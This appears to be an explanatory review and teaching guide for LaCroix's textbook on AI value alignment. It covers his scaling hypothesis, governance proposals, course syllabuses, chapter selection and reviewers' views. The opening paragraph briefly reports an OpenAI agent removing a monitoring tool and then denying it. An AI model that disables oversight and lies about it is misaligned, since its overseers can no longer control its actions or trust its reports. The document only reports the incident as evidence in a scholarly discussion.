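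In 2024, LaCroix argued that language models did not understand language. He called their output "literally meaningless" because they learn which words follow which, not what the words mean. But he also says a merely functional understanding of language may be enough to solve some alignment problems. By that standard his pessimism looks dated, since AI systems were drafting legal briefs by September 2025. However, an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool and then denied it, which shows that a system can use language well and still do what its developers do not want.

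LaCroix also suggests that if creating linguistic AI is as hard as creating human-level AI, then alignment is impossible for suitably complex systems. This doesn't follow, because the premise would make alignment very hard, but impossible only if human-level AI were impossible too.

### Does alignment get harder as systems grow?

LaCroix proposes a "scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI". According to this hypothesis, alignment becomes more difficult as systems grow in three ways:

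- **Model generality:** a system that does more kinds of task has to behave well in more situations, including some unlike its training data.
- **Deployment scope:** use in more places brings in laws and customs that developers did not anticipate.
- **Stakeholder diversity:** a system that affects more kinds of people is more likely to face incompatible demands.

If each group affected by a system has a 90% chance of accepting the system's objective, independently of the others, the chance that every group accepts it is 73% with three groups, 35% with ten and about 0.5% with fifty. Real groups are not independent, so the chance may fall more slowly than this, but it plausibly still falls as the number of groups grows.

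Common training methods can hide such disagreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. LaCroix says this usually steers models towards average preferences. If half the raters want blunt medical advice and half want gentle advice, an average may suit neither group. He grants that researchers are developing methods that preserve disagreement, such as "jury learning", which models each rater's judgement separately.

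LaCroix's contrasting case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He attributes part of its success to its narrow target, which scientists can state precisely, and to the small number of people with a direct stake in how it works.

AlphaFold is narrow, precisely specified and low in conflict, so we can't tell from it which of these features matters. PredPol's predictive policing software was also narrow, but it relied on a poor proxy and affected people with opposing interests, so a narrow system can evidently be hard to align. If LaCroix is right about language, generality may even help, because a general model can follow an explanation or ask what someone meant, while a crime-forecasting formula cannot.

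LaCroix presents the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a formal theorem. As evidence, he points to the spread of general models into education, healthcare, journalism and government, where their failures often involve conflicts between legitimate values. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures also fit his prediction that larger systems will be harder to oversee, but a few incidents at one company do not establish a trend. A proper test would compare how often similar systems fail as their users or tasks become more varied. That requires at least a rough measure of misalignment, so LaCroix needs the partial measures that his argument against measurement does not rule out.

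### Who should decide?

LaCroix concludes that alignment is an ongoing governance problem, and he assigns different institutions to each axis. Safety review boards, regulators, standards bodies and liability laws would control which objectives developers may pursue. Audits, independent evaluators and mandatory incident reports would give outsiders information that developers now keep to themselves. Public consultation, stakeholder representation and democratic oversight would give affected people a say when interests conflict.

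For a crime forecast, a regulator could forbid training on drug arrests, an auditor could compare the forecasts with independent surveys, and residents could help set the acceptable number of needless police stops. LaCroix gives no rule for cases where a remedy on one axis causes a problem on another. If the auditor needs personal data that residents want to keep private, institutions can use his framework to identify the conflict, but they have to decide how to resolve it.

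According to a rival view, agreement on a fair process is enough. LaCroix discusses a version that Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling published in 2025. As he describes it, people who disagree about values may still agree on how to choose a system's objectives. If that procedure is inclusive, transparent and fair, the system may count as aligned even though the disagreement remains.

LaCroix rightly replies that a fair procedure can still produce a bad proxy, and that people may still be unable to oversee the system. Even a perfectly representative assembly could choose to forecast crime from arrest records, and the forecasts would be just as skewed. He therefore treats fair procedures as useful mainly on the principals axis.

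He also doubts that real procedures can be completely fair, because some participants always have more power, expertise and information than others. This objection applies equally to the consultations and oversight bodies he recommends. If a vendor will accept a 20% risk of serious misalignment and a resident only 1%, an audit cannot determine whose threshold to use, so they still need a procedure that both can accept, even if it is only roughly fair.

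## How to teach with the book, and what reviewers say

LaCroix taught value alignment for several years before the book came out. Two of his syllabuses are public. They show how his view changed and can help teachers plan a course.

### From a seminar to a textbook

In May and June 2021, LaCroix ran an online seminar at the University of Toronto called "Artificial Intelligence and the Value-Alignment Problem". In the syllabus, he used the standard definition that he now rejects, asking how to align AI systems with "the values of humanity writ large". He also divided the problem into normative and technical components, as Gabriel does. Students read two chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on controlling very capable machines in the second week. They reached bias and opacity only in the last weeks, under the heading "Consequences of Misalignment".

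In the book, LaCroix moves control to the appendix. He discusses bias and opacity in the chapters on objectives and information, so he now treats them as forms of misalignment rather than as its later effects. One of the seminar's background readings had already linked alignment to economics. In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a badly specified reward to a contract that fails to cover every case.

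The seminar's grading scheme would suit a small philosophy class. An outline and a research paper of about 3,000 words counted for 60% of the grade, written questions and responses to the readings for 20%, and attendance and participation for 20%.

LaCroix taught two courses on the ethics of computing at Dalhousie every winter from 2022 to 2024. One of them, Case Studies in Computing and Society, is probably the course behind the book. In *Teaching*, a list of courses on his website, he says it focuses on control and value alignment. That fits what he told Durham University about a course he could not find a textbook for, because the existing material was too advanced or scattered across journals. His CV lists nine teaching assistants for it in 2023, so it was presumably large. He has posted a syllabus only for the other course.

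### A term at Dalhousie

LaCroix's *Social, Ethical, & Professional Issues in Computer Science* (2024) is the syllabus for a course with two 80-minute meetings a week, no prerequisites and no required textbook. The first three weeks covered ethical theory. From the fourth week, LaCroix usually lectured on Monday and held a case study or discussion on Wednesday. In week 5 the class watched two documentaries, *The Social Dilemma* and *Coded Bias*.

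For the other weeks, the table's matches to the published book are inferred from the book's section titles and Nyrup's list of the subjects in chapter 6.

| Week | Topic in Winter 2024 | Closest chapters of the book |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Consequences, duties, character, relations and rights | 8, in part |
| 4 | Data protection, privacy and security | 6 |
| 6 | Antitrust and intellectual property | 6 |
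| 8 | Generative AI | 2 |
| 9 | Data and datasets | 2 and 5 |
| 10 | Machine bias | 4 |
| 11 | Environmental costs | 6 |
| 12 | Machine ethics | 8 and 9 |

For week 8, LaCroix assigned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of large language models, and offered a draft chapter of the book, "Artificial Intelligence Today", as optional reading. That chapter was then chapter 3 and is now chapter 2. For week 12 he offered his paper with Luccioni on ethics benchmarks, which was still unpublished. He left the topic of week 13 open.

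Value alignment was not one of the weekly topics, so LaCroix could evidently teach much of the book's subject matter without its central theory. A teacher with a similar course could add the theory by giving one week to chapter 3. The film week would be a good choice, since most of the topics the theory is meant to connect come after it.

Students could earn 100 marks:

- **Quizzes, 20 marks:** twelve weekly quizzes of about ten short questions, with the best ten counting for two marks each.
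- **Individual writing, 15 marks:** one short assignment, due in week 5.
- **Group essay, 65 marks:** 5 for forming a group, 10 for a proposal, 15 for a draft, 10 for peer review, 20 for the final essay and 5 for an individual reflection.

The finished essay was worth less than a third of the marks for the group project. A group that chose a weak thesis in February would learn this before the final version was due in April, and students who had never written philosophy could earn most of their marks by working steadily. The drawback is that nearly two thirds of a student's grade depended partly on other people, although the syllabus allowed a group of one.

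Dalhousie's rules barred students from using generative AI for ideas or text unless the instructor allowed it. This ban would be hard to enforce now on quizzes that students take online over two days. The peer review took place in class, where a teacher can ask students to explain their drafts, so it may be the part of the scheme most worth keeping.

LaCroix also offered everyone two bonus marks if at least three quarters of the class filled in the course evaluation. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each student does best by skipping the form, whatever the others do. That isn't quite right, because in a class of 100 where 74 others have filled it in, the next student gains two marks by doing so. A teacher who borrows the exercise could ask the class to find this exception, as decent preparation for the economics in chapter 3.

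### Which chapters to assign

Nyrup is well placed to judge the book as a textbook, since he also teaches compulsory philosophy and ethics courses to computer science students. He likes its emphasis on questions from the philosophy of science about proxies, transparency and the place of values in research, and he finds it equally suitable for philosophy students. A teacher can assign it in roughly three ways.

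The first way to teach the book is to assign all of it in order. Nyrup says its structure closely follows LaCroix's own argument, which is a "boon" for a course built around that argument. Students would learn the definition in chapter 3 and then apply it to problems that other courses treat separately. The eleven main chapters and the appendix would also fill a twelve-week term almost exactly. But that leaves no room for the three weeks of ethical theory that LaCroix taught at Dalhousie, and Nyrup notes that the book emphasizes moral theory less than many of its rivals do. Students who have never studied utilitarianism or Kant would need some extra reading before chapter 8. They would also spend the whole term on one philosopher's framework, so a teacher should probably assign a critic as well. Nyrup's review is free to read and short enough for one class.

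A course with its own plan could use selected chapters. Nyrup thinks much of the material would suit a broader course, but he would probably not assign selections without including chapter 3 or at least spending a decent amount of class time on LaCroix's project. The chapters keep returning to the structural definition and the three axes. A student starting with chapter 5 to learn about opaque models would find a comparison with moral hazard and not know why it was there. For a week on bias, chapters 3 and 4 should be enough.

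The third option is to use chapters 1 and 2 alone, as a primer on AI. Nyrup says they "can easily stand on their own". He calls the first a good overview of AI's history and the second an "admirably clear" introduction to the technical concepts, with concrete examples for the important points and a modest number of equations. These chapters would suit a philosophy course whose students are new to neural networks, though those students would miss everything original in the book. The history seems to have a point of view, since LaCroix titles his sections on the three waves of AI "False Promises", "Empty Threats" and "Deep Hype". Some students will disagree with the last title, which could start a good discussion. Chapter 2's explanations of how training works should date more slowly than its descriptions of what systems can do.

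A teacher with only one class to spare could instead assign "Deep learning and ethics", the chapter LaCroix wrote for Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), a technical textbook that some computing students may already own.

### Many short sections

The book's breadth leaves little room for depth in Chapter 6. Nyrup lists a dozen subjects it covers, including driverless cars, copyright, privacy, energy use, accountability and human flourishing, "all in the span of twenty pages", an average of less than two pages each. For the week on environmental costs at Dalhousie, LaCroix required a 30-page chapter of Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* and a six-page paper on the energy used to train language models.

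Short sections help students who are new to the field find an essay subject, learn its vocabulary and follow the references. Nyrup finds every point clearly explained and says he will reread the relevant parts when he prepares his own classes. But two pages are seldom enough for an argument, the best objection to it and a reply, and students learn to argue by working through all three. After chapter 6, a student could name a dozen problems without being able to defend a position on any of them.

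The same format weakens LaCroix's own case. Nyrup says that many of the original arguments are scattered remarks, "merely sketched or gestured at", and notes that LaCroix admits in the preface to some tension between writing a textbook and advancing a theory. LaCroix has published several of the arguments at full length, so an advanced class could read his 2026 conference paper alongside chapter 3, his paper with Luccioni alongside chapter 9, and his 2024 paper on language alongside chapter 10.

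### The case studies

The book lists its cases, so a teacher can assign them separately from the chapters. The systems it covers include predictive policing and ChatGPT. The publisher's page also advertises a companion site with a database of further cases, but describes the site as "currently under construction". In December 2025, LaCroix's own page for the book had the contents, two endorsements and a citation, but no case studies. Teachers are therefore safer planning around the printed cases and treating any online material as an extra.

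The Dalhousie readings could fill some of the gap. In week 6, students read the complaint in *The New York Times* v. Microsoft and OpenAI, the newspaper's copyright suit over the use of its articles. The case would make a good test of the structural definition. Students could probably say plenty about what the system optimises, who can inspect its training data and whose interests it serves. They could then ask who delegated what to whom. The newspaper says it never agreed to the use of its work, so the class would have to decide whether to call it a principal. Nyrup thinks LaCroix stretches the definition too far in some cases, including copyright.

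### Other books a teacher might choose

LaCroix told Durham University that the best-known books on alignment, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), are written for a general audience, while his is for teaching and research. He also said that many academic discussions focus on speculative future AI.

That second contrast fits Russell better than Christian. Russell, a computer scientist, writes largely about how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Christian reports on present systems and the researchers trying to fix them. The blogger johanosteyn, in *AI Book Review*, lists Christian's subjects as credit scores, prison sentences, medical diagnoses and social feeds, which are close to LaCroix's.

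In Toronto, LaCroix assigned four chapters of Russell's book, mostly on the risks of advanced AI, and paired Christian's chapter on fairness with ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts reoffending. That still seems sensible. Christian's reporting would give students the people and events that a two-page textbook section has to leave out, and Russell makes a longer case for worrying about future systems than LaCroix can in an appendix.

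Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a closer competitor because it is also a textbook. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and he begins with catastrophic risks, including malicious use, competitive races and loss of control. Later chapters draw on safety engineering, complex systems and game theory. LaCroix gives AI safety one chapter and superintelligence an appendix, and writes far more about bias, opacity and the philosophy of measurement. The choice between the two books depends mainly on which harms a course covers. A teacher who wants students to understand why the two camps disagree could assign Hendrycks's opening chapter with LaCroix's chapter 3.

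### Reviews and adoption

Nyrup reviewed the book in the *BJPS Review of Books*, which belongs to a leading philosophy of science journal. He says he can "warmly recommend" it to anyone who teaches AI ethics or wants a comprehensive overview of the field. He is more reserved about the book's philosophy, where he finds many original insights but thinks many of them need "significant reconstruction" to reach their potential. He judges the book's value for teaching as an experienced teacher who has read it, and does not report having used it in a class.

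The *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published Humphreys's *Book Review* (2026) online on 11 March 2026.

The publisher prints two enthusiastic advance endorsements. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, calls the book the best he has read on AI ethics and especially praises the discussion of measurement and the appendix. Gillman Payette of the University of Calgary says readers with little background can follow the mathematics, and he welcomes the use of Western, Eastern and Indigenous philosophy. The publisher chose these comments to sell the book, so they carry less weight than a review. Payette's view that the level suits undergraduates is more credible because Nyrup reached the same conclusion.

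Web searches found no third review and no course by another teacher that assigns the book. Many teachers never post their reading lists, so some may already assign the book. LaCroix is due to lead Durham's module on the ethics of AI and data science in 2026–27, but his public course list does not include the readings.

Other AI ethics courses use different books. Southern Utah University's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2026) requires Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, and Purdue University's *AI, Ethics, and Society* requires *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, a large collection by many authors. A teacher can assign single chapters from such a collection in any order, which is harder with a book whose chapters depend on one definition.
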